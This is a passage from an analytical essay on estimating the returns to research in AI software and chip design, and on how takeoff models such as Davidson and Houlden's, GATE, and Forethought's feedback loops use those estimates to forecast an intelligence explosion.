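Ho and Whitfill argue that existing data are not enough to determine r. When they measured research effort by the number of papers on language processing, their entire 90 percent interval for r lay above 1. But that count leaves out relevant work in other fields. The transformer, for instance, uses a kind of shortcut between layers that owes much to research on image recognition. Adding all papers on images would count too much, since most of them have nothing to do with language.

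Counting only the inputs of AI companies omits academic research, which those companies also use. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. But university inventions may contribute little if they do not work at the scale of the largest models.

Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the idea production function would hold during a takeoff. Economists designed it for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and a takeoff could multiply AI labor many times within a few years. The equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

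Ho and Whitfill propose experiments. One would give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, labor could more easily replace compute. A third would measure how much progress comes from better training data and how much from better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill think an acceleration would be less likely if most progress came from data, though AI systems might improve data too.

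Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of both labor and compute. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they propose using AI labor. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

The survey could measure labor's current share, but probably not σ. In the equation above, with a weight of two thirds on compute, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 23 percent if σ is 0.7, 26 percent if it is 1 and 30 percent if it is 2. No manager could estimate the effect precisely enough to tell these cases apart. The differences become clear only when labor grows at least tenfold, so an experiment would need to compare teams whose sizes differ by that much. Only a few companies could repeat the test at the scale of the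 largest models, where it would be most informative.

### AI labor inside AI companies

Until about 2024, the number of employees was a rough measure of the labor in AI research. By 2026, AI systems were doing too much of the work for that measure to be useful. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a July model announcement, reports that the share of research compute used to run coding systems internally rose 100-fold in six months. Because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. The amount of text that OpenAI's agents processed and produced rose about 22-fold over the same period.

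Individual use grew just as fast. The median use of agents in OpenAI's research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, according to the company's *how agents are transforming work*. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400, so it had doubled twice in about three months. The heaviest users used as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds even faster recent growth among OpenAI's researchers.

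These figures could change r considerably. Suppose the company whose staff, experimental compute and software efficiency all triple each year also increases its AI labor 100-fold in a year. If AI labor averages 5 percent of research spending, total research effort grows about 3.6-fold and r falls from 1 to 0.86. At 20 percent, effort grows sixfold and r falls to 0.6, unless software progress has also sped up. Someone who counted only employees would still get an r of 1. OpenAI has not published AI labor's share of its research spending, so outsiders cannot correct r for it.

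The figures also don't measure useful work. In August OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work in its research organization, but an hour of an agent's time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI cautions that adoption figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

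AI labor has grown much faster than the supply of chips, which offers a test of whether compute is a bottleneck. In August OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since its records began in January 2025. That would suggest extra labor still helps, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly. OpenAI calls compute a limiting factor that may become more important as others diminish. Separating the two effects would require data on how much software improved per unit of compute used in experiments, which OpenAI has not published.

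### Chip research as a comparison

Chip research, like AI research, needs costly equipment as well as skilled people, and Bloom and colleagues' r of 5 for chips covers both. The comparable figure for AI is therefore one that combines staff and compute, such as Cunningham and colleagues' r of 1, rather than one based on authors or employees alone.

The two figures still treat equipment differently. Bloom and colleagues divided chip companies' whole research budgets by the wage of skilled workers to get a number of researchers, while Cunningham and colleagues measured the growth in computing power itself. Computing gets cheaper every year, so its quantity grows faster than the money companies spend on it.

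If the price of compute falls by 30 percent a year while wages stay level, a company that triples its experimental compute in a year increases its spending on it only 2.1-fold. If its staff also triples and compute makes up two thirds of the budget, research effort grows about 2.4-fold by Bloom and colleagues' method, instead of threefold. With efficiency tripling each year, r is then 1.3 instead of 1. The same effect probably raises the estimate for chips, because engineers design chips on computers that have also become much cheaper. Measuring both fields the same way would narrow the gap between them, but a difference of this size explains only a small part of it.

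AI companies have so far bought more chips and hired more people every year. Chip research is a closer comparison for that kind of progress than a field where effort is measured by the number of authors. It is a poorer guide to a software-only takeoff, because chip companies expanded their equipment along with their staff, so the record does not show what more engineers could have achieved with the laboratories of 1971. If σ were 1, an r of 5 would give a return to labor above 1 as long as labor made up more than a fifth of chip research. If engineers and equipment were complements, even an r of 5 would not have kept progress accelerating once the equipment stopped growing.

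## Whether returns stay constant over the range a takeoff would cover

An estimate of r is an average over the range of effort and technology in the historical data. In chips, research effort grew 18-fold in 43 years while transistor density grew about 3 million-fold. If AI systems did all the research on AI software and effort grew in proportion to the technology, a 3 million-fold improvement would raise effort 3 million-fold, perhaps within a few years. The chip data therefore cover about as much technical progress as a large takeoff would, but far less growth in effort.

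### Young fields and old fields

Returns can change as a field matures. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards, so a forecast made in 1985 from the previous decade's trend would have wrongly predicted that productivity would keep rising. Davidson and Houlden note that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, and suggest that software may come to resemble the average field.

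But age alone does not lower r. Transistor density grew at a steady rate for four decades while research effort also grew fairly steadily, so r stayed roughly constant over more than 20 doublings. The records for AI software cover only ten years for image recognition and four for reinforcement learning, which is too short to show a slow decline.

### The apple-picking model

In the idea production function, a single number, A, describes how far a technology has come. Two programs of equal efficiency then have the same prospects, even if one team has used up all the simple improvements and the other has skipped them. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop this assumption. They compare improvements to apples on a tree, which people can pick at any height and AI agents only up to a certain height. The share of improvements still to be found is

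h · e^(−ax − by) + (1−h) · e^(−by)

Here h is the share the agents can reach, x is spending on agents and y is spending on people. The constants a and b are the rates per dollar at which agents and people find improvements.

Suppose agents can reach 40 percent of the improvements and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people, for whom b is 0.1 per million dollars. After $1 million, agents would have found 25 percent of all the improvements and people about 10 percent. After $5 million, either would have found about 40 percent. After $10 million, people would have found 63 percent, but agents would still be at 40 percent. A company would find the most improvements by spending its first $1.8 million on agents and the rest on people.

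Agents of a given ability therefore bring a single jump in progress. Once the agents have found the improvements they can find, people continue to make progress at the same proportional rate as before. Cunningham and Shetty also write the model as an idea production function, in which human effort has constant returns and agents' effort has declining returns. An r estimated from human research could then be correct for people but too high for agents.

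Evidence from early 2026 fits this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on a small language model that he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two improvements credited to AI systems saved about 1 percent each, while Muon, a training method invented by people, had saved 21 percent. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the agents' contribution to a well-optimized algorithm was worth between a week and a month of professional work, and running the agents again did not double it. METR later tested agents on the speedrun and found that they kept up with people only on small budgets.

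In a takeoff the agents would improve, so Cunningham and Shetty add a version in which every improvement found extends the agents' reach. Progress sustains itself if improvements lie densely enough just above the current reach. For example, if finding 1 percent of all improvements brings another 1.2 percent within reach, each round is larger than the last, but if it brings only another 0.8 percent, the rounds shrink. Unlike a constant r, this version allows progress to accelerate for a while and then stall, or to stall until people find the deeper ideas that restart it, because the density of improvements can differ from one height to the next.

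Mathematics provides a partial test of how dense the improvements are. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, said AI had helped solve some 50 problems on one list and about 600 remained. He expected the next big advance in models to bring "a few more". OpenAI's October 2026 results on 372 open problems came from a different, longer list, but they were a much larger jump than Tao's remark suggested. Many problems must therefore have been only slightly beyond the reach of earlier models.

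Nobody has measured this density for AI software, and Cunningham and Shetty call the self-improvement version a proof of concept. They also assume the tree never grows, but in practice one discovery often makes others possible, which would slow the decline in returns.

### Narrowing attention in computer science

In the apple-picking model, the supply of improvements depends on the problem. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that it also depends on how widely researchers search. New breakthroughs often combine neglected ideas, as deep learning did after decades in which few researchers worked on it. If a successful method draws researchers in, fewer of them keep working on the alternatives.

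A study of 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025 measured how concentrated researchers' attention was. It took the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and calculated the Gini coefficient of their frequencies, which runs from 0, when every keyword is equally common, towards 1, when a few dominate. The coefficient stayed nearly flat until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Of all the moves researchers made between AI, computer systems and theory, 54 percent were into AI.

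Lu and colleagues then counted ideas, treating each noun in a paper's title or abstract as one. An idea counts as established once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without that status. The number of living ideas rose after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and rose further after the transformer. Each time, it leveled off and then fell. The drop was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer, and the first signs of another drop have appeared since large language models became popular in 2022.

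This does not show that r has fallen. A count of nouns measures the variety of vocabulary, and by most estimates algorithmic efficiency kept growing at least threefold a year while that variety shrank. Researchers who agree on a good method may improve it faster because they all work on it. The comparison also rests on very few breakthroughs, and Lu and colleagues consider the period since 2022 too short for a definite conclusion. The latest years are also hard to measure, because an idea counts as established only if it appears in the following year's papers, and the data end in December 2025.

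The study gives a reason returns might fall later. Researchers could keep improving the transformer quickly, then have little to turn to when those improvements run out. Copies of a single AI system might make this worse if they all favored the same approaches.

### The ceiling on software efficiency

Software can't improve forever, since no program will give a pocket calculator the abilities of a human expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI systems can first do all AI research, training efficiency will still have room to improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or between a million-fold and ten million billion-fold.

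They start with the human brain, which performs an estimated 10^24 operations while a person grows up and learns. They assume that the first AI system able to replace AI researchers will need about 10^28 operations of training, which would make it 10,000 times less efficient than a person. Allowing for uncertainty on both sides, they put this gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. The gap would be smaller if such a system needed less training than they assume.

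Davidson and Houlden then list ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people.

| Source of further gains | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Much more data relative to the size of the brain | 10–100,000 |
| A larger share of learning time spent on relevant material | 3–10 |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
| Combining the most favorable human variations | 3–10 |
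| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3–30 |
| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3–10 |

These multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives the range of 6 to 16.

The largest factor comes from applying a rule for training language models, about 20 pieces of text per parameter, to the brain. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, if we count one per second. By this standard, it is far too large for the data it learns from, and a smaller system with more data could do as well with much less computation. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a different rule. Most of the other factors are guesses.

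Even the low end of their range goes well beyond the historical record. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain for language models from 2012 to 2023, or 4.3 orders of magnitude, and Gundlach and colleagues could account for only part of it.

Physics sets a firmer limit for chips. The research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) calculates how many operations a chip could perform per joule. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per operation, the limit is about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, but only about 2 of those are possible with present chip technology. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could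 in principle go beyond this limit.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that software has room to improve by about 13 orders of magnitude, twice as much as chips. But engineers can calculate the limit for chips from known constants, and nobody knows of an equivalent for learning. Returns to chip research stayed roughly constant while transistor density rose by about 6.5 orders of magnitude between 1971 and 2014, a range equal to the low end of the estimate for software.

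### How returns fall as the ceiling nears

In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating when r drops below 1. If r starts at r₀, this happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling. The table gives this distance in orders of magnitude of training efficiency.

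| Initial r | Acceleration lasts, if the ceiling is 6 away | If it is 11 away | If it is 16 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

With an initial r of 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, and a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, progress accelerates only until software is about 70 times as efficient, and then slows. They mention that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt the acceleration would last for more than one order of magnitude.

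The straight-line decline is an assumption, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might fall early if further gains require enormous experiments, or they might hold steady until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. If they held steady, with an r of 1.2 and a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, acceleration would last for about 10 orders of magnitude, instead of 1.8 under a straight-line decline. The shape of the decline can therefore matter more than how far away the ceiling is, and there is even less evidence about the shape.

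The same assumption affects today's estimates. Davidson and Houlden start from an r of 1.7 and a ceiling about 10 orders of magnitude away, so r falls by 0.17 for each tenfold gain in efficiency. They expect about three such gains by 2030, which lowers r to 1.2. If software improves tenfold every year, as Ho now thinks most likely, r falls to about 0.85 after five years. But faster progress would also have raised the starting estimate of r, so it does not clearly make acceleration less likely.

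### Why the duplication exponent matters separately

Even if r stayed constant, the speed of a takeoff would also depend on λ, which cannot be inferred from past growth rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the same point about a more detailed model.

Suppose research effort has doubled every year and software every six months, so that r is 2. Both a λ of 1 with a β of 0.5 and a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.15 fit this history exactly. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which would multiply research labor by 900. That is almost ten doublings at once, compared with just over four in 43 years of chip research. In the table, the full 900-fold increase counts as extra research effort.

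| | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 2 | 2 |
| Immediate increase in the rate of progress | 900-fold | 7.7-fold |
| Time for the next doubling of software | 5 hours | 24 days |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The two cases have identical histories and the same r, yet the first doubling takes over 100 times as long in one as in the other. The number of human researchers never grew fast enough to reveal the difference.

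Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, and the estimate from the chess data is 0.39. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. They apply λ to the number of copies but not to their speed, because a researcher who thinks faster does not duplicate her own work. With experimental compute fixed, they also multiply λ by labor's share of research effort, which they put at one half. The exponent that determines the pace of progress is then 0.3, though they consider values from 0.15 to 0.6.

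*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or if they worked at a tenth of the speed, which suggests that adding researchers could speed it up a great deal. But adding researchers could help less than losing them hurts, because a company that loses nine tenths of its staff has to abandon promising projects, while one that expands its staff tenfold may already have assigned its best projects.

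### Limits on working in parallel

A doubling time of five hours is hard to believe, because many experiments take longer than that. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) attributes this implausible figure to the assumption that λ stays constant however many researchers there are. Ho and Whitfill's example of unlimited progress in five minutes relies on the same assumption.

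Trammell proposes that, at any moment, a field can use only a limited amount of research effort. Some steps in a training run have to happen in sequence, and researchers have to divide up the work and learn from each other's results. Better tools, which he calls parallelization technology, raise the limit. For example, simulators allow more tests at once, and software for managing AI agents lets more of them work on one project.

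If this technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual forecast holds. If it improves more slowly than that supply grows but faster than AI software improves, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it improves only enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise continually, and an r above 1 is then necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

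AI systems may be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can read each other's records immediately. But their biases are highly correlated, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He reports that hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit rises. Researchers could measure this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time.

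### Which equations lead to an explosion

In the idea production function with full feedback, dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, and A becomes infinite at a finite date if r is above 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines how much this result depends on assuming that dA/dt is proportional to a power of A.

He replaces the power with a general function, dA/dt = f(A). Growth is faster than exponential if f(A)/A rises without limit. A becomes infinite in finite time only if f(A) rises somewhat faster than that, so that the integral of 1/f(A), which gives the total time required, is finite. If f(A) = A · log A, the growth rate keeps rising but A never becomes infinite. A squares itself in equal intervals, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million.

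In this example, a 1 percent rise in A always raises dA/dt by more than 1 percent, just as it does when r is above 1. Measurements over a limited range therefore can't establish whether growth will explode, because that depends on how f behaves at levels nobody has observed. Ord still counts high returns over some range as limited evidence for an explosion.

Ord's second point is that feedback takes time. A differential equation treats it as instantaneous, but an AI developer has to design and train a new system before that system can help with the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it has a minimum, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, and A cannot become infinite in that period however much each cycle adds. A can become infinite only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period.

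Ord thinks generation times probably have a minimum. In that case, he considers it plausible that growth would rise from a human-speed exponential to a machine-speed one, then level off at a ceiling. The machine-speed phase could still be very fast. If each month-long cycle doubled software efficiency, efficiency would grow about 4,000-fold a year.

### Why a temporary acceleration would matter

No real technology can improve infinitely, so the practical question is how much progress happens before returns fall. This can be a lot even if progress never accelerates after the initial jump. Ord observes that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, which could be dangerous even without an explosion. Davidson and Houlden include a ceiling in their model and still think it more likely than not that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year.

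A low r does not quickly cancel an initial jump in the pace of progress. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every three months, and AI researchers at first make progress eight times as fast. If r is 0.6, with a β of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.3 on AI labor, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the one before. The pace returns to its old level only after 15 doublings, when software is about 33,000 times as efficient. Those doublings take a year and a half, compared with almost four years at the old pace.

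## How takeoff models set the parameter

Builders of takeoff models have to choose a value for the returns to software research, and often one for chip research as well. They take very few numbers from the evidence on crops, medicine or the wider economy. They have mostly taken the equation from growth economics, the value for chips from the falling cost of computing, and the value for software from Erdil and colleagues, which they then adjust by judgment.

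### Davidson's compute-centric model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. It measures AI development by "effective compute", which is software efficiency multiplied by computing power per dollar and by the money spent on the largest training run. Davidson's best guess was that automating all cognitive tasks requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20 percent of them, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

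He modeled software and hardware progress with semi-endogenous equations, the type Bloom and colleagues had fitted to chips and crops. For hardware, he used his estimate for GPUs, about 5.2 with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, rather than a number based on their transistor counts. His estimate is close to the r of 5 for transistor density, but the two are not fully independent, because denser chips are one reason computing became cheaper.

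With Davidson's best-guess settings, crossing the gap took about 12 years if only human investment rose. Letting AI automate part of the research and the wider economy reduced this to about 5 years. When he drew all the parameters at random from their ranges, the median fell to 3 years, and 80 percent of the results lay between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The returns to research determine only part of this forecast, since spending on training runs also grows and the takeoff ends once AI can do every task. These returns matter more in later models, which start from full automation of AI research and hold computing power fixed.

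### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models AI development as part of the world economy. Investment pays for chips and research, more capable AI automates more work, and the extra output pays for more investment.

The model assumes returns of 1.25 for software, a round figure for Erdil and colleagues' results in several fields. Its builders took a duplication exponent, λ, of 0.4 from the chess program Stockfish, because chess had by far the best data. Dividing this by 1.25 gives a β of 0.32. They used the same λ for chip research, where dividing it by Davidson's figure of 5.2 gives a β of about 0.077.

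But *GATE* measures research effort in dollars, and it assumes that 1 percent more spending increases research labor by only about 0.35 percent. It therefore reduces λ from 0.4 to 0.14 and leaves β unchanged. Each doubling of research spending then yields only 0.44 doublings of software efficiency in the long run, and 1.8 doublings of hardware efficiency.

If spending on software research grows by 50 percent a year, a ratio of 0.44 supports long-run software growth of about 19 percent a year, before any ceiling takes effect. A ratio of 1.25 would support 66 percent. Even at 1.25, software progress in *GATE* slows down under a fixed research budget rather than accelerating by itself, because better software contributes to research only by making the economy richer, which allows more spending.

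### Davidson and Houlden's adjustments

Davidson and Houlden model a company that has automated all its AI research and whose computing power has stopped growing. Their r is the return to AI labor alone, so the threshold of 1 applies to it directly. They start from Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and make five adjustments. For each adjustment, the last column of the table shows what the final r would be without it if the others stayed the same.

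| Step | Factor | r after this step | Final r without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | – | 1.4 | – |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Improvements made after training | 1.45 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 0.75 | 3 | 1.6 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | 9/16 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Returns get steeper over time | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The final value is close to the initial one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The first two adjustments together multiply r by 2.9, and the other three together multiply it by 0.3. Leaving out either of the first two would put r below the threshold.

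Davidson and Houlden think improvements made after training could be a big factor, but returns to them might diminish quickly if the underlying model does not improve.

The first of two adjustments for computing power lowers the parameter from 4 to 3, because researchers have been able to run more experiments every year and in this scenario no longer could. Davidson and Houlden keep this adjustment small because they think the most important experiments are nearly as large as the best models of the time. Those models have grown as fast as the available computing power, so researchers have not been able to run more experiments of that size, and an increase in their number cannot explain past progress.

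Whitfill and Wu started from the same idea about near-frontier experiments but found that labor and compute are near-perfect complements, a much less favorable result for acceleration. The two findings are compatible, because a constant number of large experiments may have been enough for a research staff that roughly doubled each year and still be far too few for one that has grown 900-fold. Davidson and Houlden's equation rules out this possibility by setting the elasticity of substitution to 1.

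The other cut for computing power, from 3 to 1.7, removes the progress that depended on ever larger machines. Davidson and Houlden calculate its size from the two doubling times for efficiency in image recognition, which are 9 months by Epoch AI's model and 16 months by OpenAI's measure, which follows one fixed level of performance. Progress is 9/16 as fast by OpenAI's measure. Because r is proportional to the speed of progress, it falls to 3 × 9/16, or about 1.7.

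Davidson and Houlden point out that OpenAI's measure does not hold hardware fixed either. The computing power needed for a fixed performance shrinks every year, so the measure tracks progress at ever smaller scales. Progress at a constant scale might be slightly faster, in which case the cut is too large. They also apply a ratio from image recognition to an r that already includes gains from fine-tuning and greater capability, and those gains may depend on scale differently.

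Davidson and Houlden use evidence from other fields only in the last step, where they cut r from 1.7 to 1.2. They justify lowering r by saying that returns diminish more steeply in most other fields, citing Bloom and colleagues and a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues. But the size of the cut comes from their assumption that r declines in a straight line as software nears its ceiling. The cut is fairly mild, since moving r even halfway, in proportional terms, from 1.7 to the American economy's 0.3 would lower it to about 0.7.

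### How the forecast changes with r

Davidson and Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of a median of 1.2, and treat equal proportional steps within that range as equally likely. About 58 percent of the distribution lies above 1, which is why they put the odds that progress accelerates after the initial jump at roughly 60 percent. With the same factor of three on either side, the odds would be 50 percent for a median of 1 and 74 percent for a median of 1.7.

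In 57 percent of their simulations, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happens within one year, and in 18 percent, at least ten years of progress does. They assume that software has been doubling every three months and has accounted for half of all AI progress, so making three years of progress through software alone takes 24 doublings, and making ten years takes 80.

To see how these results depend on r, suppose as a simplification that r stays constant and progress starts at eight times its recent pace, their median. With their median exponent of 0.3 on AI labor, software doubles about 8 times in the first year if r is 0.4, 24 times if r is 0.9 and 32 times if r is 1. Three years of progress in one year is possible even if r is slightly below 1, although in their full model r falls over time and would have to start somewhat higher. Ten years of progress in one year, from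 the same starting pace, requires progress to keep accelerating.

Another version of the model starts earlier, while AI systems are still taking over the research, so it omits the reduction in r for steeper diminishing returns. Its median r is 1.7. The share of simulations with at least ten years of progress in one year rises from 17 to 32 percent, but the share with at least three years rises only from 56 to 59 percent. Davidson and Houlden also moved the ceiling further away in this version, so the higher r explains only part of the difference.

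These models draw r and the exponent on AI labor at random, then calculate β from the two. They draw r directly, even though β is the more basic quantity, because past growth rates are evidence about r, not about β by itself.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Project's model

Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on how fast AI software has become more efficient. A newer model, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), focuses on "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. It was built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group expects better taste to drive any software explosion, because once AI systems write all the code, the number of experiments depends mainly on the supply of computing power.

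In this model, research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments a company can run, and software follows the idea production function with λ equal to 1. If each doubling of effective compute doubles taste m times, progress can accelerate through taste alone when m is greater than β. This is a version of the condition Cunningham and colleagues use, with 1/β as the returns to research and m as the response of research effort to better software. Even if a field's β carried over perfectly to AI, it would not be enough to forecast a takeoff, because the forecast also depends on m, which has no counterpart in the history of crops or chips.

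With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, taste alone is enough for acceleration in 38 percent of simulations. The model gives a 26 percent chance that AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43 percent chance that it does so within three. Lifland's own estimates are 30 and 60 percent. He raised the three-year figure mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the rest of the economy, which could sustain a takeoff even if software research alone could not.

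The model has 33 parameters, many of which are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 and criticizes the larger model for being extremely sensitive to assumptions about time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In most simulations with the simpler model, AI efficiency rises by a factor of 1,000 to 10 million by 2035, and research output by a factor of 300 to 3,000. The researcher who built it suspects that current trends in computing power and automation will produce extremely powerful AI even without fully automated coding or superhuman research taste.

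### Chip research as part of the takeoff

A takeoff model can also include chips directly, because better chips run more AI researchers. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself, if people do not deliberately slow it down.

| Feedback loop | Odds that it accelerates alone | Odds together with the loops above it |
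|---|---|---|
| AI improves AI software | 50% | – |
| AI improves chip technology | 65% | 75% |
| AI and robots produce more chips | 80% | 90% |

The odds for chip technology are higher than those for software because the measured returns are much higher. Forethought starts from an r of about 5, based on Davidson's 2023 work. If labor makes up 60 percent of the inputs to chip research, the return to labor alone is about 3. Better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI, which roughly doubles r to 6. Forethought then lowers it to 4 to account for returns that fall over time. The software estimate starts at 1.4 and ends up around 1. The chip estimate could therefore fall by three quarters before it reached the threshold of 1, while the software estimate is already close to it.

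Odds of 65 percent seem low for an r of 4. If that figure were as uncertain as Davidson and Houlden's estimate for software, a factor of three either way, its whole range would lie above 1. With the same uncertainty, odds of 65 percent would correspond to a median r of only about 1.4. Forethought makes a further deduction, without giving a number, because experts think current chip technology is approaching its physical limits. That deduction, or doubt about the whole calculation, must be large to bring the odds down to 65 percent. The odds also concern only whether each doubling comes sooner than the last. The chip loop could accelerate and still be slower than the software loop, because factories have to make the new chips.

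For chip production, Forethought argues that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which already puts r at about 1. Any improvement in the robots raises it further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

When several loops operate together, their r values add. If a doubling of research labor yields 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of computing per dollar, the number of AI researchers that a given budget can support rises by 1.1 doublings. That is more than the original doubling, so progress accelerates, although neither loop could sustain acceleration alone.

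If the loops were independent, odds of 50 and 65 percent would give at least an 82 percent chance that one or the other succeeds. Forethought's combined odds are lower, at 75 percent, because the loops share ways of failing. For instance, if greater intelligence hardly helps with research because experiments are the bottleneck, all of the loops are weaker.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a general model of research sectors that make one another more productive. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite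 growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as task automation advances fast enough.

Automating even 5 percent of chip research could matter because chips have a high r. In a simplified version with two sectors, suppose AI does all software research but only 5 percent of chip research. Doubling the supply of AI researchers then raises chip research effort by 0.05 doublings, which, with an r of 5, improves chip technology by 0.25 doublings. Software therefore needs an r of only 0.75, instead of 1, for the two together to accelerate. In a sector with the American economy's r of 0.3, the same 5 percent would contribute 0.015 doublings.

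This use of the chip data requires only that returns to chip research stay high and that cheaper computing leads to more AI research, not that software resembles chips.

### Combining other fields with a direct estimate

None of these models formally combines the returns measured in other fields with a direct estimate for software. The following example, which is an illustration and not a forecast, shows how to combine them and how much the result depends on the choice of fields.

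Before seeing any data on AI software, we could treat its r as one more draw from the distribution that produced the values of 5 for chips, 1 for listed firms, 0.3 for the American economy and 0.2 for crops. We use the logarithm of r because an r of 2 is then as far above the threshold of 1 as an r of 0.5 is below it. The natural logarithms of the four values have a mean of −0.30, which corresponds to an r of 0.74, and a standard deviation of 1.45.

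Suppose also that the direct estimate for software is 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm. This means about a two-thirds chance that the true value lies between 0.73 and 2.0. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the best combination is an average in which each counts in proportion to one over its squared standard deviation:

- direct estimate: 1/0.5² = 4
- other fields: 1/1.45² ≈ 0.48

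The other fields therefore get about 11 percent of the weight. The combined median for r is 1.14, and the probability that r is above 1 is 61 percent, compared with 64 percent for the direct estimate alone.

Without chips, the median falls to 0.89 and the chance to 40 percent. The other three fields average only 0.39, and their values are closer together, so their weight rises from 11 to 26 percent. If only the average had changed, the chance would still be 55 percent. Most of the effect therefore comes from the higher weight, which reflects the impression that research fields are much alike.

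Three fields are too few to support that impression. Allowing for uncertainty in their average raises the chance from 40 to about 45 percent, and allowing for uncertainty in their spread as well would reduce their influence further.

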